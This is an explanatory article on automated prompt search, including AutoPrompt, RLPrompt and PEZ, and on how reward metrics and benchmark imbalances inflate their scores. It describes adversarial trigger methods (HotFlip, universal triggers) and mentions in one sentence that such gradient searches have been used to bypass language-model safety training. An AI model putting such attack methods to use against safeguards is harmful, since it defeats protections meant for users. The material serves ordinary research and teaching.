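# Automated prompt search by gradients and reinforcement learning, and what its scores miss

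## What an automated prompt search does

A prompt is text given to a language model along with a question to steer its output. It can be an instruction, a few worked examples or any other string of words. Automated prompt search uses an algorithm to write that text. The algorithm proposes prompts, runs the model with them, scores the outputs and keeps the prompts that score well. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Much of the appeal is that a new prompt costs far less than retraining a large model, and that writing prompts by hand is mostly intuition and trial and error. But the algorithm selects prompts only by their scores, so whether the winning prompt is also the most useful one depends on how good the scoring is.

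### How much wording matters

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With no further instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. Adding a line that cast it as an expert adviser changed nothing. Jo then added a few lines asking for the situation, task, action and result, in that order, and the model answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials. When given the relevant facts instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly in only 6 of 20.

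This tiny study covers one question and one model, but it isolates the effect well because only the text around the question changed. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same ten-line prompt scored 100 out of 100 on the next version of the model. Jo then tested the four-step instruction inside the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, in two versions, and it scored 0 and 6 out of 20. Jo's explanation is that the product's other instructions, such as one to lead with specifics, pushed the model to answer first and reason afterwards. How well a prompt works therefore depends on the model and the surrounding text, so a search can't establish a prompt's quality for every model and context.

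Larger tests show the same sensitivity in ordinary benchmark questions. For *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and generated about 20 rewordings of each, discarding any that changed the correct answer. The answer to one problem, the total thickness of four books, is 188 mm. The model Phi-4 got it right with the original wording, a very polite wording, and a version set in an artist's studio. When the problem was reworded as a string of short questions, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Across 500 grade-school maths problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wordings. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one wording, but only 38.2% under all of them.

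Those outer figures take the best or the worst wording separately for each problem, so no single prompt would produce either of them, and the gap between them can only widen as the number of rewordings grows. Some behaviours are also less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 questions about decisions with paraphrases of them and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. By contrast, *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel a model's inventions are, found that Mistral Large 4 was the most sensitive model in its paraphrase comparison. Its mean score was 5.16 under the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 under five paraphrases. A search over wordings can improve results only where wording affects them, which varies by model and by task.

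### Tokens, embeddings and two kinds of prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines as units of input that are usually smaller than a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* describe these lists as points in a space with many dimensions, where tokens of similar meaning lie close together. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on these numbers.

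A search can therefore look for either a discrete prompt or a soft prompt. A discrete prompt consists of actual tokens, so a person can read it (though it may read as nonsense) and paste it into any other model. A soft prompt consists of numbers that the search sets directly, and these need not match the embedding of any real word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, add a hybrid kind that combines the two. Soft prompts are easier to optimise, but they are hard to interpret, fit only the model they were made for, and can't be used with a service that accepts only text. The methods discussed here search for discrete prompts.

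### The problem and its size

Call the fixed model that does the task the task model, $M$. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $T$ the number of tokens in the prompt, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of example inputs, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative. The search is then for

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in V^T} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R\big(M(z, x_i)\big)$$

The goal is to find, among all strings of $T$ tokens, the string $z$ for which the task model's outputs get the highest average score $R$. This is essentially the formulation in *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), with the average over examples written out.

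The search tries to raise the score $R$, which is called the reward. Often the reward is a single metric, a rule that turns outputs into a score. For classification, the metric is usually accuracy, the share of right answers. For summaries and translations, where many different texts could be right, *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, and BERTScore, which compares their embeddings. A reward can also combine several metrics.

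Trying every prompt is impractical. With five positions to fill from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^5$ possible prompts, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Testing a billion per second would take about ten million years, and each test requires running the task model on a whole batch of examples. Each additional token multiplies the number of prompts by 50,000. Practical methods therefore look at only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and none can guarantee that the prompt it returns is the best one.

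### Why a gradient cannot simply be followed

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than a prompt has tokens, yet gradients make it possible to train them routinely. For each number that goes into a calculation, the gradient gives how fast the result would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes these slopes for all the numbers at once. The training program shifts each number a little in the direction that improves the result, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Soft prompts can be improved the same way because they are only numbers.

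With words, the method fails at the last step because a prompt can only contain whole tokens. Suppose the prompt contains the token "movie", and the gradient at its embedding indicates that a slightly larger first number and a slightly smaller second one would help. There is almost certainly no token with that embedding. The search could replace "movie" with another token, such as "film", but that may change the embedding so much that the gradient measured at "movie" no longer predicts the effect.

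Rounding a finished soft prompt to real words causes similar difficulties, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list among the field's open problems in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*. Some methods match the optimised numbers to the nearest entry in a list of prepared candidates, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the list. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) use the gradient only to suggest which replacement tokens to test.

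### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning requires much less, because it can work from a prompt's final score without any information about how the score came about. In prompt search, the learner is a second model, the prompt writer, which assigns a probability to each token it might write next. It samples a batch of prompts from those probabilities. The task model runs with each prompt, the scoring rule returns a reward, and training makes the choices behind the higher-scoring prompts more probable. After many rounds, the prompt writer mostly produces prompts that score well.

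A reward provides less information than a gradient because it is one number for the whole prompt, rather than a slope for every number in every embedding. In RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, the reward arrives only after the last token is in place, and it doesn't show whether the first token or the fourth deserves the credit. The prompt writer can learn this only by comparing many prompts, and each comparison requires more runs of the task model.

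Reinforcement learning can search for prompts without access to the task model's internals. Computing a gradient at the prompt requires the task model's weights, which rules out models that a company offers only as an online service. Computing a reward requires only queries, in which the researcher sends the task model a prompt and an input and then scores the output. Training does use gradients to change the prompt writer, but that is a separate model that the researcher controls. Some scores, however, use the probability that the task model gave to each output token, and Ramnath and colleagues point out that this limits where they apply, because a closed model may not reveal those probabilities. RLPrompt's reward for classification is of this type.

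Li and colleagues sort the field into four families: gradient methods; reinforcement learning; evolutionary methods, which mutate and recombine prompts and keep the best; and methods in which a language model proposes the revisions. The last family includes reflective optimisers such as GEPA, which revise a prompt based on its failures. Ramnath and colleagues instead divide the work by stage: obtaining the first prompts, evaluating them, generating new candidates, choosing which to keep and deciding when to stop. Cui and colleagues sort methods by what they change and by what criterion, among other things, and leave out reinforcement learning. The categories can overlap. EvoPrompt, for example, is an evolutionary method that uses a language model to make the mutations.

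### Which examples count

The formula averages over a set of examples, and a prompt can suit those examples better than it suits the task. Researchers guard against this by dividing their data, as Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) did in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. Their program ran a prompt on a training set and collected the wrong answers, and a language model used those errors to propose revised prompts. They used a second set, which they call the validation set and others call the development set, to choose which revision to keep. After the search, they ran the chosen prompt on a held-out set of 200 questions that the search had not used.

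The search did not improve accuracy on those held-out questions. Across six datasets, the starting prompts averaged 74.5% and the optimised ones between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the search had to work with. This is limited evidence, because the search ran for only three rounds and used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, both to do the task and to revise the prompts. But it does show why the held-out questions have to stay out of the search. The prompt that scores highest on the development set does so partly by luck, and the more prompts are tested, the larger the part luck is likely to play in the top score. The smallest development set in this experiment had 50 questions, so one lucky answer raised a prompt's score by two percentage points.

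The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains that an optimiser reduces error on the data it has, whereas the goal of learning is low error on new data. A held-out set measures that difference, but it doesn't show whether the metric was the right one.

### What the search raises, what the paper reports, what the user wants

Even with clean data, a search may optimise a different quantity from the one reported. AutoPrompt, for example, searches for tokens that raise the probability the task model gives to the correct label, but Shin and colleagues report accuracy for sentiment analysis. If a new prompt raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 on a review the model already classifies correctly, the optimised quantity improves a good deal but accuracy does not change. With two labels, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 on another review barely changes the optimised quantity but raises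 accuracy, because the model now classifies that review correctly.

Gradient-based search optimizes probability rather than accuracy because probability changes smoothly. Accuracy changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide the search. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward, so it can in principle optimize the reported metric directly. That removes the mismatch, but it also makes the resulting prompt depend more on how good the metric is.

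Neither number fully measures what the user wants. Deng and colleagues warn that a search rewarded for the probability of the right label may find prompts that push the model towards the same label for every input. Exploiting flaws in a reward to raise it is called reward hacking. Text metrics are also easy to exploit, because dropping the word "not" from a summary barely lowers its word overlap but may make it state the opposite of the original.

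The first scoring program in Jo's car-wash experiment checked answers for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked any that contained both as ambiguous. Since sensible answers discuss both options, every prompt scored 0%, including those that mostly produced the right advice. When Jo rewrote the scorer to detect which option the answer recommended, large differences between prompts appeared. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, likewise found that the choice of success measure strongly affects how capable a model looks.

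Jo's faulty scorer was easy to catch because a row of zeros looks wrong. A search using it would have stalled, since all the prompts would have tied. A scorer that overrates a few bad prompts is more dangerous, because the search will tend to find those prompts and return them with high scores.

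## AutoPrompt: choosing prompt words with gradients

Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt to measure how much knowledge a language model contains before anyone trains it for a particular task. A badly worded prompt can make that knowledge look smaller than it is, so they wanted a program to find a good one. They worked with versions of BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (355 million) that are small by current standards. Both are masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text. The method also works on models that generate text from left to right, as long as the blank comes at the end of the prompt.

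### Turning a task into a blank to fill

To classify a film review, AutoPrompt uses a template with the review first, then several trigger tokens, then a mask token that marks the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every review. In the best prompt for RoBERTa, they are "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Two sets of label tokens turn those probabilities into an answer. For RoBERTa, "marvelous" and "philanthrop" count towards positive, and "worse" and "incompetence" towards negative. If $V_y$ is the set of label tokens for the label $y$, and $x$ is the whole prompt with the review in it, then

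$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "marvelous" a probability of 0.10, "philanthrop" 0.04, "worse" 0.03 and "incompetence" 0.02. The positive total is 0.14 and the negative total is 0.05, so the prediction is positive. The remaining 0.81 belongs to words that count for neither label.

Raising the total for the correct label can even lower accuracy. If, for example, new trigger tokens raise the positive total from 0.14 to 0.30 and the negative total from 0.05 to 0.32, the score for a positive review more than doubles, but the prediction becomes wrong. A prompt can therefore score much higher just by making the model more likely to fill the blank with any of the label tokens.

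### One step of the search

All the trigger tokens start out as mask tokens, so the first prompt is just a review followed by a row of blanks. The program then improves one position at a time:

1. It runs the task model on a batch of labelled examples and computes the gradient of the correct labels' log-likelihood (the logarithm of their probability) at the embedding of one trigger token.
2. It takes the dot product of that gradient with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, meaning that it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The $k$ tokens with the highest products become the candidates.
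3. It puts each candidate into the prompt in turn and runs the model on a separate batch, which gives $k$ real scores.
4. It keeps the prompt with the best real score and moves on.

After each iteration, the program measures the label likelihood on development data that it doesn't use to choose tokens. When the search ends, it returns the prompt from any iteration that had the highest likelihood on this data, and the researchers measure that prompt's accuracy on a held-out test set.

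With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every replacement at one position would take 50,000 forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) on a batch. Computing the candidate list takes about as much computation as one forward pass and one backward pass. Testing the $k$ candidates on the list then takes $k$ more forward passes, and $k$ was 10 or 100 in the sentiment search.

### The estimate, worked through

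Let $f(e)$ be the log-likelihood of the correct label when the trigger position has the embedding $e$ and everything else stays fixed. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at the current embedding. For a new embedding $e'$ close to $e$, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$f(e') \approx f(e) + (e' - e) \cdot g$$

so the estimated gain from the swap is

$$(e' - e) \cdot g = e' \cdot g - e \cdot g$$

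The last term, $e \cdot g$, involves only the current token, so it is the same for every candidate. Subtracting it does not change their order, so AutoPrompt can rank the candidates by $e' \cdot g$ alone.

Take embeddings with only two numbers, a gradient of (0.8, −0.5) and a current token at (0.2, 0.4). The table shows three possible replacements.

| Token | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Estimated gain |
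|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.04 | 0 |
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| B | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.70 | −0.66 |

With $k = 2$, A and B go on to the real check and C drops out without a test.

These estimated gains can be impossibly large. A gain of 0.79 in log-likelihood multiplies the probability by 2.2, so if the correct label already had a probability of 0.6, the estimate would put the new probability at 1.32. This happens because the approximation is linear, while the true function has to level off.

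For the same reason, B may beat A in the real check. Suppose the slope along the first number weakens as that number grows, with a second derivative of −1, while the slope along the second number stays constant. Moving to A changes the first number by 0.8, which reduces the estimated gain by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$, to 0.47. Moving to B changes the first number by only 0.1, so its gain stays close to the estimate, at about 0.725. The real check also uses different examples, so a token that happened to suit the first batch can do worse on the second.

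### Where the estimate came from

The estimate comes from research on fooling text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for small spelling changes that would make a classifier fail. One story they tested described the mood in the Soweto township. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

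HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ means removing the 1 at $a$ and adding a 1 at $b$. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, then the estimated change in loss is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement in the text. To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts at each stage. The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence.

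Mathematically, this is the same estimate as AutoPrompt's. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one embedding, so the slope for token $b$ equals the dot product of $b$'s embedding with the gradient. With an ordinary embedding table, the two calculations rank tokens identically, although Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, list AutoPrompt's use of embedding gradients as an improvement over HotFlip. They also point out a real difference, which is that AutoPrompt tests several candidates before choosing one.

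Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) took the step from altering one text to finding a reusable string in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for a few tokens that would mislead a model when placed before any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search averaged the gradient over a batch of reviews so that the string would not depend on any single one. It also had to exclude words that express sentiment, because adding a word such as "amazing" could make negative reviews look positive, which would meet the objective without revealing any weakness in the model.

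AutoPrompt keeps most of this procedure but reverses its purpose by choosing trigger tokens that raise the probability of the correct label. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both papers. Other researchers have used the same kind of search to get past the safety training of language models.

### Choosing the label tokens

The label tokens are obvious when the answer is itself a word. But nobody knows in advance which words a model would predict for a pair of unrelated sentences, so Shin and colleagues automated the choice of label tokens too.

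The method relies on how the model fills a blank. It computes a vector $h$ for the blank, and each word $w$ has an output embedding $w_{\text{out}}$. The larger the dot product $h \cdot w_{\text{out}}$, the more probable the word. The researchers first train a simple logistic classifier to predict the label from $h$:

$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot y + \beta_y)$$

Here $y$ is the weights that the classifier learns for a label, and $\beta_y$ is a constant for that label. AutoPrompt then feeds each word's output embedding into this classifier in place of $h$ and uses the highest-scoring words as the label tokens. This works because when $h$ points in the direction of a label's weights, words with embeddings in that direction also become more probable. The chosen words are therefore ones that the model already tends to predict for examples with that label.

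The chosen words range from sensible to baffling. On film reviews, BERT's words for the positive label included "extraordinary" and "partnership", and its words for the negative label included "worse" and "unconstitutional". In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the words for contradiction were "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", while the tokens for neutral pairs were fragments such as "ponents" and "lary". RoBERTa's predictions of contradiction were right 84.9% of the time, against 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt works best for ideas that a single word can express naturally.

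The choice of label tokens affected accuracy more than the number of trigger tokens, which made little difference. Increasing the label tokens per class from one to three raised validation accuracy on sentiment analysis by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa.

### Results on sentiment and entailment

The sentiment test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. For comparison, the researchers wrote one prompt by hand before running the search. It consisted of the review, then "this movie was", then the blank, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label tokens. The entailment test used SICK-E, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Because 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, the researchers also made two balanced versions, one with all three labels and one without the neutral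 pairs.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, while fine-tuning retrains the model itself.

| Model and method | SST-2 | SICK-E, original | SICK-E, balanced, 3 labels | SICK-E, balanced, 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | – | 56.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BERT, manual prompt | 63.2 | – | – | – |
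| BERT, AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 85.7 |
| BERT, linear probe | 83.4 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, manual prompt | 85.2 | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa, AutoPrompt | 91.4 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, linear probe | 88.8 | 72.6 | 49.4 | 91.1 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.7 | – | – | – |

AutoPrompt beat the manual prompt by 19.1 points with BERT and 6.2 with RoBERTa. The gain held on new data, since test accuracy was slightly higher than development accuracy for both models. But the prompts differed in more than their trigger tokens. AutoPrompt also chose its own label tokens, up to five per class, and learned from labelled reviews, whereas the manual prompt had one word per class and no training data. Extra label tokens alone added 5 to 10 points, so some of the advantage probably comes from them. A single handwritten prompt is also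 a poor measure of what a person could achieve with a few attempts.

The entailment results are more mixed than the paper describes. Shin and colleagues call AutoPrompt "comparable" to fine-tuned BERT on the two-label version, although it trails by 8 to 10 points. The linear probes beat AutoPrompt on that version and on the original data. AutoPrompt did clearly better on the balanced three-label version, where it reached 69.3% with RoBERTa, compared with 49.4% for the probe.

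They also tested small training sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, repeating each run ten times. A bug affected these results in the conference version, and the figures were later corrected. In the corrected results, fine-tuning did better than AutoPrompt on sentiment. On entailment, AutoPrompt matched fine-tuned BERT and did much better than fine-tuned RoBERTa, which sometimes failed to learn at all.

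### What it cost and where it failed

The sentiment search took two days on eight GPUs and covered two candidate counts, three label-set sizes and four prompt lengths. If every combination ran once, that makes 24 searches of about 16 GPU-hours each. Anyone with the same model can reuse the resulting prompt, which is a few words of text, so the search only has to be done once per task and model. The search also needs labelled examples, whereas a person can write a prompt without them.

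Shin and colleagues name imbalanced data as one weakness. On the original SICK-E, a prompt that makes "neutral" more likely for every pair raises the score on more than half the examples, and nothing in the search rules it out. They found that AutoPrompt often chose such prompts. RoBERTa's 65.0% on the original data is only 8.3 points better than always answering "neutral", while its 69.3% on the balanced data is 36 points better than always giving one answer. Balancing the training data reduces the problem, but the score still doesn't penalise a prompt for ignoring the input.

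The search is also greedy, which makes it brittle. It changes one token at a time and keeps whatever scores best at that step. If "box office" would help but neither word helps alone, the search is unlikely to keep one long enough to find the other.

On two other datasets, QQP and RTE, both AutoPrompt's prompts and handwritten ones did little better than chance. QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE is another entailment test. These results don't prove that BERT lacks the relevant knowledge, because a better prompt might exist.

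### Keeping the numbers continuous until the end

AutoPrompt moves directly from one real token to another. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed an alternative called PEZ, which keeps a soft prompt throughout the search. At each step, PEZ finds the real token nearest to each soft embedding, computes the gradient at those real tokens, and applies it to the soft embeddings. It replaces the soft embeddings with real tokens only at the last step.

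An example with one number shows the advantage. Suppose two tokens have embeddings at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves the prompt 0.2 towards 1. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every step goes from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0 each time, so the prompt never changes. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, which moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1 and the prompt changes. Small gradients can therefore add up over many steps, and one noisy batch has less influence.

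Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on GPT-2 Large with ten-token prompts. It scored 88.1% on SST-2, about the same as the 87.6% and 88.3% of two rivals that round at every step. On a news classification task it scored 77.1%, against 74.4% and 74.6%. One of the rivals, labeled AutoPrompt, is a simplified version that follows the gradient and rounds, without testing candidates in forward passes. Wen and colleagues left out the full procedure because of the computation it requires, so their results don't show that PEZ beats the original AutoPrompt.

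Restricting prompts to real words also still reduced accuracy. A soft prompt reached 93.4% on SST-2 and 92.8% on the news task, nearly 16 points above PEZ. However, the discrete prompts could be reused on other models. With an added term that favoured fluent text, PEZ prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times larger, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

PEZ can also recover a prompt from a picture. Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to search for words whose embedding was close to the image's. They then gave the words to an image generator and measured how closely the new picture resembled the original. Longer prompts always came closer to the target according to the CLIP model used in the search, but the generated pictures stopped improving at around 16 tokens because the search was overfitting to that model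 beyond this length.

Rounding to a real token only at the end can work less well than trying real tokens throughout. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used gradients to reconstruct text from GPT-2's internal vectors. Its method kept the embedding continuous and chose a real token once, after the optimisation. An existing method that tried a real token at every step recovered all 100 test texts exactly and took 0.65 seconds per token, against 17.8 seconds for the paper's standard version. Unlike prompt search, this task has a single right answer that the program can recognise and stop at. When the continuous method failed, the correct token was usually near the optimised embedding but wasn't the nearest. Running more optimisation steps and testing up to 10,000 neighbouring tokens, instead of 2,000, raised exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5%. AutoPrompt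 tests real candidate tokens for the same purpose.

### How accurate the gradient estimate is

Wu and colleagues searched for glitch tokens, which are faulty vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat correctly. They used the gradient to predict which tokens would make the model most uncertain. Because this estimate is least reliable for large jumps between embeddings, they considered only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token. Widening the neighbourhood generally reduced the number of glitch tokens they found in the first 1,000 attempts, which they attribute to a less accurate approximation. Staying close to the last glitch token may also help because earlier work had found that glitch tokens cluster together.

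Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate more directly. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to a pattern, such as a topic or a word. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches, tried new single-token replacements and recorded where the gradient had ranked each successful one.

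Among replacements drawn from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, those near the bottom of the list improved the prompt almost as often as those near the top, but the highest ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient scores improved the prompt more often. So the gradient is useful for cutting the vocabulary to a shortlist, but poor at ordering the tokens on it. It also consistently undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

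This supports AutoPrompt's use of real checks and suggests that a very short candidate list will miss good tokens. It doesn't measure AutoPrompt's own error rate, because activating a feature is a different objective from raising a label's probability. The same study confirmed that greedy search can be brittle. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text.

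The gradient may not be worth computing when there are few options. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) used a similar estimate to edit answers instead of prompts. The tasks were logic puzzles and short forms with several blanks, and the search changed one or two blanks at a time to raise the probability the model assigned to the whole answer being correct. With Qwen3.8-27B, gradient-chosen changes solved 10 of 128 puzzles and 53 of 68 forms, compared with 7 and 54 for random changes. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, they solved 7 puzzles and 19 forms, compared with 11 and 17 for random changes. These differences are too small to favour either method, and the gradient version took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long.

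The result doesn't necessarily apply to prompts, because each blank in the forms had between 2 and 10 options, which gave a random change a fair chance of being useful. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most random changes are useless, so a rough filter saves far more work.

### Where the method is still used

The procedure works with any objective that has a gradient. In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021) wanted vectors that capture how two words, such as Paris and France, are related. They kept AutoPrompt's search but replaced the label likelihood with a loss that is lower when similarly related pairs have similar vectors. The search ran for 50 steps with 50 candidates per step, and took considerably longer than any other part of their system.

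More recently, researchers have used the search in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *ContextBench* (2025) includes a test of how well such methods can write fluent text that activates any of 205 internal features. ADAPT, a method by Cardoso and colleagues, starts with text to which the model assigns high probability, then mixes replacements chosen by gradients with ones drawn from the model's predictions. It produced a stronger activation than the gradient search on 70.4% of 486 features.

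The original HotFlip estimate is also still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) deals with companies that train a cheaper model on a better model's written reasoning without permission. One of its methods estimates which word replacements in that reasoning would most harm the model trained on it. It uses the formula derived above, including the subtraction of the current token's embedding, which matters because the program compares replacements at different positions, where the current tokens differ.

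Newer gradient methods for improving task prompts have moved in two directions. GReaTer, one of the optimisers in the toolkit *GREATERPROMPT* (2025), has the model write out its reasoning and computes the gradient through those steps, so that small models can improve their own prompts without relying on a larger one. *EmbedGrad* (2025) starts from a readable prompt and adjusts its embeddings without converting them back to real tokens. The adjustments are so small that the closest real token to each embedding is always the original one, so converting the result to text would give back the starting prompt and lose the improvement.

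One workaround for closed models is to search on an open model and transfer the prompt, as Wen and colleagues did. Li and colleagues describe another, ZOPO, which replaces the gradient with an estimate built from the scores of similar prompts.

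## Did AutoPrompt's prompts reveal facts or teach them?

Shin and colleagues also used AutoPrompt to measure how many facts BERT had learned in training. AutoPrompt's prompts scored more than a third higher than handwritten ones, and the team concluded that BERT had learned more facts than earlier tests had shown. The following year, two groups replied that much of the increase came from patterns in the facts used for the search.

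### The test and the scores

The test was LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A prompt turns the fact into a sentence with a blank at the end, "Dante was born in ...", and the model is right if "Florence" is its most probable word for the blank. The share of facts it gets right is called precision-at-1. Shin and colleagues used the part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each and single-token answers.

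LAMA came with one handwritten prompt per relation and no training data. Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts per relation that were not in the test, and used them to search for five or seven trigger tokens to put between the subject and the blank. The seven-token prompts scored 43.3%, compared with 31.1% for the handwritten prompts and 34.1% for the best single prompts that Jiang and colleagues had found by mining and paraphrasing text.

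On a second test set, which came from the same source as most of the training facts, AutoPrompt scored 45.6% and the handwritten prompts 26.4%. AutoPrompt's lead was wider than on the first test set, as one would expect if its prompts had partly fitted the training data. But about two-thirds of the widening came from a drop in the handwritten prompts' score, so this is only weak evidence of fitting.

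### The argument that BERT knew more

The inference from these scores has four steps:

1. The search doesn't change BERT's weights, so whatever BERT knows about a subject, it learned before the search began.
2. The prompt is the same for every subject, it contains no answers, and none of the test facts appear in the training facts.
3. A correct answer must therefore come from BERT. A bad prompt can hide knowledge but no prompt can create it, so any prompt's score is a lower bound on what BERT knows.
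4. AutoPrompt's prompts score higher than the others, so BERT knows more than the others showed.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, also concluded from soft prompts that the knowledge in language models "was previously underestimated".

The claim that no prompt can create a correct answer is the weak point, because it assumes that facts about some subjects are no help with others. As Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, put it, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help you predict where John Donne was born. But if most of the people in a dataset were born in the same city, a few hundred examples are enough to learn which city to guess.

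Shin and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They barred proper nouns and any answer in the training data from the trigger tokens, to stop the search from "cheating" by putting common answers in the prompt. Even so, they found that the prompts often just favoured the most common answer, as with the unbalanced entailment data.

### Scoring 60% without knowing anyone

Suppose a test covers where 1,000 people work, and the answer for 600 of them is London. Prompt A makes the model answer "London" for everybody, which scores 60% even though the model has used no information about any individual. Prompt B doesn't favor any answer, and the model answers correctly for the 450 people whose workplaces it learned in training, so it scores 45%.

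AutoPrompt compares likelihoods instead of accuracy, but it can still favor a prompt that ignores what the model knows. If prompt A always gives London a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.02 to each of the 20 cities that share the other 400 facts, the average log-likelihood of the right answer is $0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.02 \approx -1.87$. If prompt B gives the right city 0.9 for the 45% of people the model knows about and 0.01 for the rest, its average is $0.45\ln 0.9 + 0.55\ln 0.01 \approx -2.58$, so the search would keep prompt A.

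On a test with the same number of facts for each of the 21 cities, prompt A would score about 5%, while prompt B would still score 45% if it worked equally well for every city.

LAMA has relations like this. French is the answer to 60% of its questions about native language. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out that Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, because the data includes many small islands near the Antarctic coast.

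A prompt of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 78 bits, which is enough to single out one common answer but far too few to record hundreds of separate facts. Soft prompts hold much more, but they are slow to memorise. In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (2021), a model with a tuned soft prompt needed over 200,000 training updates before it began to learn random word pairings, whereas a fine-tuned model had generally learned them after about 20,000.

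### Searching on models without the knowledge

Zhong and colleagues first tested how well the training facts alone could predict the answers in LAMA. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. A simple classifier that guessed from the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

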